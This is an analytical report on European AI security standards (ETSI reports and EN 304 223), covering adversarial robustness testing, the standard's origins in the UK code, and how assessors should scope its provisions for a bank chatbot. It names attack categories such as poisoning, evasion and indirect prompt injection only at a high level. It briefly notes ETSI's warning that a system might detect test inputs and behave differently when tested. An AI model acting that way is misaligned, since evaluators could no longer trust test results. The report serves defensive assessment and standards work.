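|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Full | High | High | Low |
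| PGD | Full | Low | High | Medium |
| Carlini/Wagner | Full | Low | Low | Very high |
| Square attack | None | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Rotation and translation | None | High | Low | High |

A supplier who tests only with FGSM has done a quick test with a weak attack. The ratings need careful reading because ETSI rates the square attack's query efficiency as low in its table but describes it as high in the text.

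The size of a change depends on how the tester measures it. Suppose an attack adds 0, 3 and −4 to the values of three pixels. The L₀ distance is the number of pixels that changed, which is 2. The L₂ distance is the straight-line distance, √(0² + 3² + 4²) = 5. The L∞ distance is the largest single change, which is 4. A limit of 4 would allow this attack under L∞ but forbid it under L₂. According to ETSI's survey of defences, such measures do not reflect human perception very well.

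A test result can be meaningless if the test doesn't limit how much an attack can change the input. ETSI notes that the Carlini/Wagner attack has no such limit, so it always succeeds. The useful result is the size of the change it needed.

ETSI also warns that testers must make sure the system was not built to recognise the test inputs and behave differently during the test. Keeping some of the inputs secret from the supplier would help.

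### Deciding that an output is wrong

A test needs an "oracle", a way to decide whether the output is correct. Oracles are harder to build for machine learning than for most software, because nobody knows the right answer for every possible input. Adversarial tests largely avoid this problem. The tester takes an input whose correct label is known and makes a change too small to alter that label, so any other answer is an error.

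For other tests, ETSI describes statistical oracles, which give a probability that the output is wrong, and pseudo-oracles, which use indirect evidence. One pseudo-oracle looks for numerical errors inside the program. Another compares the system with a reference system. The reference may also be wrong, and two models trained on similar data may make the same mistake. A third uses the known relations from metamorphic testing. For example, if the chatbot gives different telephone numbers for the bank when a customer rewords a question, at least one answer is probably wrong, even if the tester doesn't know the correct number.

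### Coverage, and the missing pass level

Software testers often measure how much of a program's code their tests have run. ETSI describes similar measures for neural networks. The simplest is neuron coverage, the share of the network's neurons (its small computing units) that the tests activate above a threshold. Suppose a network has four neurons, one test activates neurons 1 and 2, and another activates neurons 2 and 3. Together they activate three of the four, so coverage is 75%.

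ETSI's formula gives a different result because it counts a neuron only if every test input activates it. Only neuron 2 qualifies, so coverage is 25%. Adding tests could never raise that figure, which defeats the purpose of the measure. ETSI's formulas for related measures require only one suitable input per neuron, and ETSI presumably intended the same here.

A finer measure divides the range of values each neuron took during training into equal sections and counts how many the tests reach. "Surprise adequacy" uses the neurons' responses to measure how different a test input is from the training data.

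None of these measures can establish that a model is secure. ETSI says they are not enough to make networks more robust and should not be used alone, citing research that found little correlation between coverage and robustness. For example, a supplier's report of 95% neuron coverage indicates how varied the tests were, but not how many attacks would succeed.

ETSI prefers direct measures of robustness for deciding when to stop testing. A model is locally robust around an input if every change up to a distance δ leaves its classification the same. Another measure, the Lipschitz constant, limits how fast a model's output can change with its input. For example, suppose the correct class leads the next one by 2 points and this lead can shrink by at most 10 points per unit of change in the input. Then no change smaller than 2/10 = 0.2 can alter the classification. Calculating such limits can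 be infeasible for large networks.

ETSI sets no overall pass level. A test case "passes" if it detects no vulnerability and "fails" if it detects one, but ETSI gives no value for δ, minimum number of test cases or maximum share of failures. The goal is "to be specified before testing, e.g. as a robustness requirement". Another ETSI report on testing machine learning, TR 103 910, contains metrics for correctness, robustness, bias and security, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*.

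### Using the reports in a specification

If the bank is writing the security specification for its chatbot, it can use ETSI's grid to check that the supplier has considered each type of attack. It can then ask why the supplier rejected the alternatives. It can also use the list of test techniques to refuse a test plan that relies on one weak attack.

Both reports are informative, so neither obliges the supplier to do any of this. In the 2024 edition of the mitigation report, ETSI gives no warranty that the content is "technically accurate or sufficient". If the bank wants the supplier to sanitise its training data or test with PGD, it has to write that into the contract. It also has to specify the measure of distance, the largest change the model must withstand, the number of inputs and the acceptable share of failures. Because most published methods concern image classifiers, the bank would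 first have to decide what counts as a small change to a customer's question.

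## Tracing the requirements from the UK code to the European Standard

ETSI's baseline requirements began as a code of practice on AI security that the British government wrote, consulted on and took to ETSI. This history helps assessors because the government publicly explained its wording of many provisions, and ETSI's standard gives few explanations.

### From guidelines to a European Standard

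The UK code began with *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the NCSC published in November 2023 with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) used the guidelines to draft a voluntary code with 12 principles, which it published for comment in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. DSIT also drew on research it had commissioned. A literature review found 45 different recommendations in 67 sources. In a survey of 350 businesses that used AI or were considering it, 47% had no security practices specific to AI, and another 13% were unsure.

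| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | The NCSC publishes its guidelines |
| 15 May to 9 August 2024 | The government consults on a draft code |
| 31 January 2025 | The government publishes the final code and an implementation guide |
| April 2025 | ETSI publishes TS 104 223 |
| 8 September to 8 December 2025 | National standards organisations consult and vote |
| 8 December 2025 | ETSI adopts EN 304 223, version 2.1.1 |
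| 31 March 2026 | Deadline for national organisations to announce the standard |
| 30 September 2026 | Deadline to publish it nationally and withdraw conflicting standards |

The UK government had planned to submit its text to ETSI in September 2024, but the final version, *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), still describes the submission as a plan. ETSI published the Technical Specification, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), less than three months after that version. The European Standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), has the same title, so a contract should cite the number and version.

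The deadlines for national adoption follow ETSI's default of three months and then six more, apparently counted from the end of December. Some countries moved much faster. Slovenia ended its public enquiry on 30 November 2025 and published the national standard on 6 January 2026, according to the catalogue entry for ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026). Both adoption deadlines have now passed, so buyers may see the same text with a national prefix on its number.

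The duty to withdraw conflicting documents applies only to national standards. The UK code is a government publication, so it can stay online beside the European Standard. The UK government promised to update the code and its guide to mirror ETSI's versions.

### What the consultation measured

DSIT received 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations, according to the UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). Of the organisations that gave a location, 54% were in the UK, 26% in North America, 11% in Asia and 7% elsewhere in Europe. Five governments, ten trade associations and nine membership bodies replied, according to the NCSC's slides, *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*.

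| Question | Answers | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a voluntary code, followed by an ETSI standard, the right approach? | 116 | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| Should the code include this principle? (asked for each of the 12) | 101 to 108 | 83% to 90% | 5% to 9% | 6% to 9% |
| Do the actions in the code have enough detail? | 107 | 45% | 32% | 23% |
| Are any principles or provisions missing? | 100 | 50% | 30% | 20% |

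The high support for the principles is weaker evidence than it looks. DSIT asked whether each principle belonged in the code, and many people who said yes also asked for different provisions under it. For principle 1, on staff awareness, 58 supporters added comments, most often to suggest new provisions. DSIT also rewrote much of the text after the consultation. Principle 4 received 84% support when it was called "Ensure decisions on user interactions are informed by AI-specific risks". It is now about human responsibility for AI systems, and most of its provisions are new or rewritten. Principle 13, on disposing of data and models, was not in the draft, so there is no consultation figure for its support.

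The answers about detail matter most to an assessor. Respondents who found the detail sufficient were the largest group, at 45%, though the government described them as a majority. Even among them, the most common comment was a request for more detail, such as sub-provisions or implementation guidance.

### A guide instead of more provisions

The government responded to these requests by commissioning an implementation guide from the IT company Kainos. It decided against adding sub-provisions because it did not want the code to be prescriptive and thought respondents supported the existing level of detail. ETSI later published the guide as TR 104 128.

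This decision still limits what an assessor can enforce, because the guide only gives examples. Several concrete duties in the draft became vaguer or disappeared between May 2024 and January 2025, though others became clearer.

| Subject | Draft of May 2024 | Code of January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Review of security training | "Shall", at least every six months | "Shall", regularly |
| Attackers' motives and possible routes | "Shall" list them in a document | Left to the guide |
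| Assets | "Shall" know where they are | "Shall" keep a comprehensive inventory |
| Restoring a known good state | "Shall" be able to | "Should" be able to |
| Hashes of model components | "Should" document hashes or signatures | "Shall" release hashes |
| Red teaming, in which testers act as attackers | "Should" be part of evaluations, or other adversarial testing | Not mentioned |
| Resisting attacks | No general provision | "Shall" ensure that systems withstand them |

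An assessor could have checked the six-month interval by comparing the dates on two versions of a training course, but to check "regularly", the assessor has to decide how long is too long. The government removed all such periods to avoid overly prescriptive requirements, but a stated interval would have followed ETSI's rule that requirements include limiting values for anything quantifiable.

Red teaming was dropped because some respondents found the testing provisions too detailed and noted that there was no agreed international framework for it. That would be a fair objection to a requirement, but the draft had only recommended red teaming.

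Other changes made the requirements easier to check. An assessor can compare an inventory with the systems actually running, which is easier than judging whether those responsible "know where their assets reside". One respondent had asked what the hashes were for. The final provision includes their purpose, which is to let other parties verify that a component is authentic, and makes releasing them a requirement.

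The new requirement to withstand attacks, now provision 5.1.2-2, is the one most closely connected to the poisoning and evasion attacks in ETSI's reports. It is in the final code but was not in the public consultation draft. The government says a few respondents suggested it. The provision specifies no level of resistance and no test, so an assessor has to find both elsewhere.

The government's response is useful for finding out why a provision changed, but its numbering is unreliable, so it is safer to match provisions by content. For principle 3, it swaps the histories of two provisions. It says that draft 3.5, on applying controls to risks, became 3.4 and changed to "shall". In the published code, 3.4 is about continuous monitoring and uses "should", while the text on controls is in 3.1.3 and uses "shall". The response also places two provisions on documenting training data under principle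 7, but the published code has them under principle 8.

### Objections to a new code, and to a voluntary one

The trade association techUK represents more than 1,000 companies. Most of the members who contributed to its *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2024) saw no need for a new national code. They argued that companies already follow general standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on managing information security and NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, and that the bodies that publish them could add AI risks and controls through ordinary revisions. In their view, a separate code would divide a small pool of specialists and give companies another document to reconcile with the government's codes on software and cyber governance. Members also considered the draft too immature to become an international standard.

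The government replied that 80% of respondents supported its plan and that it would continue to work with other standards bodies. It also tied the principles more closely to AI risks. None of this explains why existing standards could not have included the new provisions. Adam Leon Smith, an expert on AI standards, gave a better answer in *Cyber Security of AI Call for views* (2024), the response from BCS, the professional body for IT. He said that companies had accepted baselines for securing a Windows server or a Java application, but none for a machine learning model.

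Individual provisions support both sides. Provision 5.2.2-4 requires a published policy for reporting vulnerabilities, which would suit any software company, and techUK had already described its predecessor as generic. Provision 5.2.4-2 requires developers to document how they obtained public training data, which makes sense only for machine learning. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 27001 therefore probably has evidence for some of ETSI's provisions but will need new records for others.

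Other critics wanted binding rules. Steve Sands, who chairs the information security group at BCS, argued that a substantial part of the market will ignore anything voluntary. BCS also asked for mandatory reporting of security breaches and quarterly reports on risk. Some techUK members doubted that a voluntary code would influence the companies most in need of guidance. techUK cited the precedent of security rules for consumer devices, which by its count took about eight years to go from a voluntary code to law.

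The UK government answered that it would first build international agreement on a baseline. In the call for views, it had said that it needed to understand the evidence better before regulating. It planned binding requirements only for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI systems. The government again cited the 80%, but support for a plan does not show that companies will follow a voluntary code. A baseline that companies have already tried could make a later law easier to write, provided someone measures how many adopt it. The government said in 2024 that it intended to monitor adoption.

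The government chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. It also knew the organisation, and says it led the work on ETSI's *Data Supply Chain Security* (2021), the Group Report GR SAI 002. The speed of publication in 2025 supports the last of its three reasons. One techUK member doubted that the United States or China would accept a standard from a European body and preferred direct work with NIST. ETSI has members from more than 60 countries, but only national standards organisations vote on a European Standard, so their approval doesn't show whether the United States or China would accept it.

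### What ETSI changed

The code and both ETSI documents each have 13 principles and 72 provisions, in the same order. ETSI changed only the numbering. The code's provision 6.4 became 5.2.2-4, where 5.2.2 is the clause for principle 6 and the final 4 is the original provision number. Provision 8.1.2 became 5.2.4-1.2.

| Phase | Principle | ETSI's clause | Provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Awareness of threats and risks | 5.1.1 | 5 |
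| Design | 2. Designing for security | 5.1.2 | 9 |
| Design | 3. Evaluating threats and managing risks | 5.1.3 | 7 |
| Design | 4. Human responsibility | 5.1.4 | 5 |
| Development | 5. Identifying and protecting assets | 5.2.1 | 7 |
| Development | 6. Securing the infrastructure | 5.2.2 | 6 |
| Development | 7. Securing the supply chain | 5.2.3 | 6 |
| Development | 8. Documenting data, models and prompts | 5.2.4 | 6 |
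| Development | 9. Testing and evaluation | 5.2.5 | 6 |
| Deployment | 10. Communication with users and affected entities | 5.3.1 | 5 |
| Maintenance | 11. Updates, patches and mitigations | 5.4.1 | 4 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitoring behaviour | 5.4.2 | 4 |
| End of life | 13. Disposing of data and models | 5.5.1 | 2 |

*From the code to the Technical Specification.* Apart from spelling, ETSI changed the wording of only five provisions.

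- Provision 5.1.2-7 recommends checking that an outside provider follows ETSI's document, where the code named itself.
- In 5.2.4-3, "may" became "can" in a sentence about sharing the log of changes to prompts. The code had defined "may" as indicating that something is possible, which is ETSI's meaning of "can", so the sense is the same.
- Provision 5.5.1-1 has the same change of verb. ETSI also inserted a missing "against", because the code spoke of protecting security issues.
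- Provisions 5.2.1-4 and 5.2.1-4.1, on protecting and cleaning data, gained cross-references.

Two cross-references seem to point to the wrong clauses. ETSI refers readers to clause 5.2.3 for details on securing data, but that clause covers the supply chain. It refers them to clause 5.2.2 for provisions on open source, but that clause covers infrastructure and doesn't mention open source. The references would fit better if swapped, since 5.2.2-3 restricts where non-public training data can be located and 5.2.3-2 deals with poorly documented external models. Similar references appear in the May 2024 draft but not in the final code, so ETSI may have worked partly from an earlier version of the text.

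ETSI's more important changes were to the definitions. It added that Developers can be "providers" under the EU AI Act, and that System Operators can be "deployers", or providers if they change the system. BCS had asked for such a mapping in 2024. ETSI also extended the definition of System Operators to those responsible for a system's ongoing maintenance, so a contractor who only maintains the bank's chatbot is more clearly covered than under the UK code. ETSI dropped the code's table of examples, which said that vendors who merely resell AI models were unlikely to be in scope.

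ETSI also changed the glossary, removing four of the code's 15 terms and adding eight, mostly general machine learning vocabulary such as "input data". One of the removed terms was "inference attack". Provision 5.1.3-1 still names membership inference as an attack that threat modelling should cover, but the document does not define it.

ETSI changed none of the 72 provisions when it upgraded the Technical Specification to a European Standard. According to the NCSC slides, the upgrade was meant to ensure alignment with the EU AI Act, but the sentences linking roles to the Act were already in the Technical Specification. The upgrade changed the document's standing, but its legal effect depends on further steps by the European Commission.

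The European Standard differs from the Technical Specification mainly in its references. The Technical Specification listed 21 outside documents as normative, meaning necessary for applying it, including a company framework from Cisco, a beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and a superseded draft from NIST. Taken literally, this might have required a supplier to study all of them. In the European Standard, ETSI moved all 21 to the informative list and stated that conformance does not require them, so an assessor can't fail a supplier for ignoring them. ETSI also added a reference to TS 104 216, its specification for assessing conformity with the standard.

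Some traces of the UK code remain in the European Standard. The definition of End-users still refers to expectations in "the voluntary Code", which the standard never identifies. ETSI also copied the code's odd definition of Affected Entities as people and technologies that AI systems do not directly affect. The standard is supposed to indicate who is primarily responsible for each principle, but it does not do so for principle 10. The 2024 draft of the code included that line, but the final code omitted it and ETSI did not restore it.

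Most of these traces are harmless, and the provisions for principle 10 do name the responsible parties. But the traces show that the vote did not lead to close editing, so an assessor who finds an ambiguous provision can't assume that the national organisations discussed it and chose to keep it.

### How much came from ETSI's earlier reports

The text of the requirements shows little sign of ETSI's earlier reports on threats and defences, although the order of publication suggests that the requirements grew out of those reports. When ETSI (2026) announced the European Standard in January, it traced the principles to TS 104 223 and credited international organisations, government bodies and experts, without mentioning the UK code.

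The European Standard has no normative references. Only two of its 25 informative references are ETSI documents, the implementation guide and TS 104 216, and both exist to support the baseline. The list omits the problem statement, the mitigation report and the threat ontology, so a supplier can meet the baseline without using any of them. The government listed 19 sources for the draft code, none of them from ETSI.

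The standard's content also suggests that it draws on the UK code. Its introduction names indirect prompt injection as a risk particular to AI, as the UK code does, but neither edition of ETSI's problem statement mentions this attack. The standard's definitions of adversarial attack, data poisoning and model inversion match those in the UK code's glossary almost word for word.

ETSI's earlier work likely still had some influence on the code through experts, who could have brought ideas into it without citing a report. The NCSC was a founding member of ETSI's AI group, and the British government says it led the work on data supply chains there. Provision 5.2.1-4.1, on checking data before training and again when a model learns from user feedback, deals with a problem that ETSI had studied for years.

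### A specification that did grow from ETSI's own work

ETSI developed another set of requirements from its earlier research. In February 2023, the old industry group published GR SAI 009, a Group Report on a security framework for AI computing platforms, the hardware and software on which companies train and run models. Cadzow's 2025 slides listed TS 104 033 as a work item called "AI Computing Platform Security Framework". The finished specification, ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), is dated May 2026.

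In ETSI's 2 June announcement (ETSI, 2026), Cadzow said the specification builds on the framework the group had previously developed. Moving from report to requirements this way took more than three years, while the UK code, whose provisions were already written when it arrived, became a Technical Specification in less than three months.

TS 104 033 is narrower and more technical. It applies to platforms in data centres and in edge computing, where processing happens close to the user, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. ETSI describes three layers: mandatory security requirements and their associated functions, recommended components to carry out those functions, and interfaces through which other software can use them. The requirements are meant to protect models and data in storage, in transit and in use from threats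 such as model extraction and data leaks.

Suppose the chatbot company rents computing power from a cloud provider. Provision 5.2.2-1 of the European Standard, EN 304 223, requires the company to identify "appropriate measures" to secure its models, data and training pipelines. TS 104 033 gives the cloud provider more specific requirements for its platform. ETSI says the two documents align in their principles and five phases, but the European Standard does not refer to TS 104 033. The company can therefore claim conformity with the European Standard while using a platform that does not meet TS 104 033, unless its customer's contract requires both.

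## Deciding which of the 72 provisions apply, to whom and with what force

It is easier to assess a system against EN 304 223 by settling the system boundary first, then the roles, then the conditions, and only then sorting the provisions by verb. Working through the provisions in order wastes effort because some bind another company, some depend on events that may never happen, and 23 contain no requirement. A company that sorts by verb first gets a list that includes requirements only its supplier can meet.

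### The system boundary

ETSI defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The definition doesn't mention learning, so read literally it could cover a spreadsheet that forecasts sales from a fixed formula. The scope clause includes deep neural networks and generative AI but doesn't say which simpler systems are excluded. No provision requires a company to write down where it draws that boundary, so the company and the assessor have to agree on one.

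The inventory required by provision 5.2.1-1 is a good starting point because it must include the connections between assets. For the bank chatbot, it would list the downloaded base model, the version the company trained further, the old support conversations, the bank's help pages, the customer feedback and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). A boundary around the model alone would leave out the help pages, where an outsider could plant instructions for the chatbot.

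The bank's account system can stay outside the boundary. But if the chatbot can look up balances, provision 5.1.2-6 requires its permissions on that system to be risk assessed and limited to what its functions need. The assessor then examines the chatbot's access to the accounts, but not the security of the account system as a whole.

The standard is "not designed for" academics who create and test AI systems only for research and will not deploy them. This exemption doesn't mention companies, so a firm that wants to leave out an experimental model should rely on the boundary instead. It also no longer applies once someone decides to deploy the system. A university that turns a prototype into a product may struggle to show that it assessed AI security risks when deciding whether to create the system (5.1.2-1), or to reconstruct where its public training data came from (5.2.4-2).

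### The five roles

ETSI sorts everyone around an AI system into five roles: Developers, System Operators, Data Custodians, End-users and Affected Entities. One organisation can hold several roles. The table assigns these roles for the chatbot, assuming that the chatbot company hosts it and the bank embeds it in its website.

| Party | Role | Examples of provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Firm that published the base model | Developer, and Data Custodian for the original training data | Document the origin of public training data (5.2.4-2), release hashes (5.2.4-1.2) |
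| Chatbot company | Developer and System Operator, and Data Custodian for the feedback | Assess the risks of the base model (5.1.2-4), test before deployment (5.2.5-2), keep logs (5.4.2-1) |
| Bank | System Operator, and Data Custodian for the support conversations | Ensure that the chatbot's use suits the sensitivity of those conversations (5.1.2-5) |
| Customers and bank staff who use the chatbot | End-users | Protect sensitive data (5.2.1-4) |
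| Someone whose details a customer types in | Affected Entity | Receive support after an incident (5.3.1-3, a recommendation) |

The chatbot company is a Developer because it adapted a model. Its role would be less clear if it only used another company's model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. In the UK government's table of examples, which ETSI dropped, an organisation that only uses third-party AI components is likely to be a System Operator. But ETSI's definition of a Developer includes anyone who creates or adapts an AI system, even if they don't change the model.

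ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the implementation guide, supports the wider reading. In its first scenario, an organisation uses an API to build a chatbot on another firm's model. The guide gives this organisation measures for meeting provisions that bind only Developers. One is to keep every version of the system prompt, to meet the audit trail requirement in 5.1.2-3.

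Of the provisions that contain a requirement, ten name only Developers as the party that has to act, nine name only System Operators and one names only Data Custodians. A company that calls itself only a System Operator therefore leaves out the ten Developer requirements. If the company wrote the system prompt, connected the model to data or trained the model further, the assessor should treat it as a Developer of the system.

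Two parties can also share a role. The bank and the chatbot company are both System Operators, and 5.3.1-1 requires System Operators to explain to End-users how their data will be used. ETSI doesn't specify how to divide such a duty, so the contract should. Both Developers and System Operators must publish a vulnerability disclosure policy (5.2.2-4), but the assessment before deciding to create a system (5.1.2-1) is the duty of a System Operator "and/or" Developer, so one of them can do it for both.

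### When the model's Developer does not follow the standard

If the firm that published the base model has never claimed to conform to EN 304 223, it has broken no commitment, because the standard is voluntary. Its duties still don't pass to the chatbot company, so an assessor can't fail the chatbot company for lacking records of web pages that another firm collected years earlier.

The company does take on other duties by choosing that model. It has to carry out due diligence on the provider (5.1.2-7), assess the AI-specific risks of the component (5.1.2-4) and re-run evaluations on the released model (5.2.3-3). Under the second half of 5.1.2-7, the company *should* ensure that the provider follows the standard. This is a recommendation, so the company can still conform if the provider doesn't follow it.

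If the model is also poorly documented or poorly secured, three more requirements apply. The System Operator has to be able to justify the choice in writing (5.2.3-2) and share that document with End-users in an accessible way (5.2.3-2.2). Both the Developer and the System Operator need mitigating controls and a risk assessment (5.2.3-2.1).

ETSI's guide illustrates all three with a chatbot builder that picks a thinly documented API because it handles many languages well. The builder justifies the choice with performance benchmarks, tests the API with hostile inputs, limits the rate of requests and gives users a summary of the risks. The rule therefore lets a company build on a model it knows little about, provided it records its reasons and takes some precautions. ETSI sets no standard for how good those reasons have to be.

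Some requirements can't be met with paperwork, because the company needs something from the supplier. These cause more trouble with a rented model than with a downloaded one:

- Provision 5.3.1-1 requires the System Operator to tell End-users whether anyone will use their data to retrain a model. A company that hosts its own copy knows the answer. A company that sends every conversation to a provider has to ask, and if the provider won't answer, the company can't give its users accurate information.
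- Provision 5.2.3-4 requires System Operators to tell End-users about a model update before it happens. With a downloaded model, the company chooses the date. A provider that changes a rented model without warning makes this impossible.

The provider has matching duties in the standard, such as supplying the information for 5.3.1-1, but these don't help if it hasn't agreed to follow the standard, so the company needs the same terms in its contract. In another of the guide's examples, a chatbot builder changes provider after the first one refuses to accept contract terms on encryption, data retention and a ban on retraining with customer data. ETSI lists this example under 5.2.2-6, which only recommends that cloud contracts support compliance. But a company that rents its model may have no other way to meet requirements elsewhere in the standard.

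### Conditional provisions

Twelve provisions open with "if" or "where", and eleven of these contain a requirement. Others have a condition further into the sentence. For each conditional provision, the company should record whether the condition holds and why. The table does this for six provisions, using some invented details about the chatbot.

| Provision | Condition | The chatbot company's situation | Result |
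|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-6 | The system interacts with other systems or data sources | The chatbot reads the bank's help pages | Applies |
| 5.1.4-3 | Human oversight is a risk control | Staff approve any reply about a disputed payment | Applies |
| 5.2.2-2 | The Developer offers an API to external customers | The bank's website sends questions to the company's server | Applies |
| 5.2.3-2 | A model or component is not well documented or secured | The publisher doesn't disclose its training data | Applies |
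| 5.2.4-1.2 | The Developer makes model components available to others | The company hosts the model and gives nobody a copy | Does not apply |
| 5.5.1-2 | The company decides to decommission the system | It has made no such decision | Not yet triggered |

Two of these results are easy to get wrong. Provision 5.2.2-2 applies because the bank's website needs an API to reach the chatbot, and ETSI defines an API as tools and protocols that let software systems communicate. The company may mark the provision as not applicable because it thinks of its product as a chat window. An attacker could also send automated queries through the same API.

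The last row needs its own label because "does not apply" would suggest that the company can ignore the provision. When the company retires the chatbot, Provision 5.5.1-2 will require it to involve Data Custodians and securely delete data.

Provision 5.1.4-3 is the only requirement under principle 4, on human responsibility, and it applies only where human oversight is a risk control. This gives the company an incentive to stop counting staff approval as a control, because it would then have no requirement left under that principle. An assessor should therefore check whether the company's risk assessment relies on people catching errors, even if its list of controls doesn't mention human oversight.

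ETSI warns that some provisions for Developers are "less applicable" to systems that involve open-source models, but it doesn't list them. An assessor can't use this warning directly, because a requirement either applies or doesn't. They have to consult the implementation guide, which marks some measures as not applicable for a small organisation that releases a model openly.

In most cases the wording of a provision gives a sounder reason for treating it as not applicable. The guide marks API rate limits as not applicable to the open model. A Developer who only publishes a file for download offers no API, so the condition in 5.2.2-2 isn't met anyway. Similarly, 5.4.1-1 requires security updates only "where possible". The guide also exempts the small organisation from some measures, such as a formal risk management framework, because of its size. EN 304 223 has no exemption for small organisations,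 so a small company can choose a lighter measure but can't drop the requirement.

### Sorting by verb

By this report's count, the December 2025 text has 49 provisions that contain "shall" and 23 that contain only "should". The standard does not give these totals.

| Phase | Principle | Contain "shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Awareness of threats and risks | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Designing for security | 8 | 1 |
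| Design | 3. Evaluating threats and managing risks | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Human responsibility | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Identifying and protecting assets | 6 | 1 |
| Development | 6. Securing the infrastructure | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 7. Securing the supply chain | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Documenting data, models and prompts | 3 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Testing and evaluation | 2 | 4 |
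| Deployment | 10. Communication with users and affected entities | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Updates, patches and mitigations | 2 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitoring behaviour | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Disposing of data and models | 2 | 0 |
| | **Total** | **49** | **23** |

Four of the 49 mix both verbs (5.1.2-7, 5.1.3-1, 5.1.3-2 and 5.2.4-1), so 27 provisions contain some advice. The assessor has to separate duties from advice sentence by sentence in three of these, and within a single sentence in 5.1.2-7. The totals also count each provision once, even if it contains several duties. Provision 5.2.2-3, on development environments, uses "shall" three times.

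ETSI mostly requires companies to control their assets and supply chain, and mostly advises them on human oversight, testing and monitoring. Of the 13 provisions on assets and supply chain (Principles 5 and 7), 12 contain a requirement, compared with only four of the 15 on oversight, testing and monitoring (Principles 4, 9 and 12). For example, the chatbot company has to log system and user actions (5.4.2-1), but it can conform without analysing the logs for anomalies, because that is only a recommendation (5.4.2-2).

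The guide suggests one possible reason for the lighter treatment of monitoring. For a company that builds a chatbot on a rented model, it recommends no action on monitoring internal states (5.4.2-3), because another party operates the model. Such a company couldn't meet a universal requirement to monitor those states, but this doesn't explain why reading its own logs is optional.

The table slightly understates ETSI's testing requirements, because 5.2.3-3, on re-running evaluations, falls under the supply chain. It is less clear whether updates must be tested. Provision 5.4.1-2 only recommends new security tests after a major update, but 5.2.5-1 requires a Developer to have tested all models, applications and systems that it releases. If an updated chatbot counts as a new release, the tests are compulsory, but ETSI doesn't define a release. The chatbot company retrains its model every few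 months, so it should settle this question in the scope, and it is safer to treat each retrained model as a release.

ETSI writes in the guide that companies follow the recommendations unless these are inappropriate, for example because of the type of model. This expectation is stricter than the "should" in the standard, but it doesn't turn the 23 provisions into requirements.

### What provision 5.1.3-1 requires

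Provision 5.1.3-1 is the main provision on threat modelling, and its two sentences differ in force. Under the first, Developers and System Operators "shall analyse threats and manage security risks to their systems". Under the second, threat modelling "should" include regular reviews and address AI-specific attacks, such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference.

A company whose analysis covers stolen passwords and server failures but no attack on the model could therefore claim to meet 5.1.3-1. An assessor who fails the company under this provision for leaving out membership inference would be treating advice as a requirement. The three attacks are also only examples, since they follow the words "such as", so a company that follows the advice does not have to cover exactly those three.

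Other provisions close much of this gap. The assessment before creating a system (5.1.2-1) and the assessment of external components (5.1.2-4) both have to include AI security risks. Disaster recovery plans have to account for attacks aimed at AI systems (5.2.1-3). An assessor who finds no AI-specific threats in the analysis should check whether these provisions were met.

ETSI only recommends regular reviews, but provision 5.1.3-1.1 requires threat modelling whenever someone introduces or changes a setting that creates a security risk. Provision 5.2.4-3 treats system prompts as part of a model's configuration. If a prompt therefore counts as a setting, the chatbot company has to consider new threats each time it rewrites the prompt, which may be more often than any regular review.

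The word "evasion" does not appear in the standard. The closest provision is 5.1.2-2, which requires systems to withstand "adversarial AI attacks". ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs so that it produces errors or unintended outcomes. That definition covers evasion and also fits prompt injection, which the standard mentions only in its introduction. "Backdoor" does not appear either, but the definition of data poisoning is broad enough to include backdoors planted through training data.

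So a company can leave evasion out of its threat model without breaching 5.1.3-1, but 5.1.2-2 still requires its system to withstand such attacks. ETSI's guide does define evasion and lists it among the threats a fraud detection company should model.

### Drafting traps

Several passages can lead even a careful reader to the wrong scope, so the company and the assessor should agree on how to read them before the assessment begins.

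- ETSI's "primarily applies to" lines are not a reliable guide to who has to act. The line for principle 2 omits Data Custodians, but 5.1.2-5 binds them alone. The line for principle 7 includes them, but none of its six provisions mentions them. The text of each provision is the better guide.
- Some requirements name nobody. For example, AI security training "shall be tailored" to staff roles (5.1.1-1.1). Here the "primarily applies to" line is useful after all.
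- In 5.1.1-2.2, which requires organisations to train "developers" in secure coding, the lower-case word evidently means programmers and not the Developer role.
- End-users "shall protect sensitive data" under 5.2.1-4, so a literal reader would have to check the bank's customers. Customers make no claim of conformity, and the assessor can leave them out.
- The odd definition of Affected Entities, as those whom AI does not directly affect, matters little for scoping. The only provision that mentions them is 5.3.1-3, which is a recommendation. ETSI probably meant those whom a system affects although they don't use it.
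- The two doubtful cross-references in principle 5 add no duties. The clauses they point to apply on their own terms, so an assessor can ignore the references.
- One requirement is hidden in an explanation. The last sentence of 5.2.2-3 gives a reason for separate development environments, and within it states that non-public training data "shall only be present" in the training and development environments. Read literally, this would forbid the bank to keep its support conversations in its own customer records once the chatbot company has trained on them. It makes more sense to apply it to the copy made for training.
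- Provision 5.5.1-1 requires a company that transfers or shares ownership of a model to "securely dispose of" it. A company that shares ownership would then have to destroy something it still partly owns. In the guide, ETSI describes procedures for securely transferring *or* deleting the assets, which is more workable.
- ETSI defines threat modelling as something done during design and development, but 5.1.3-1.1 requires it at any stage of the lifecycle. The provision should prevail, or a deployed chatbot would escape it.
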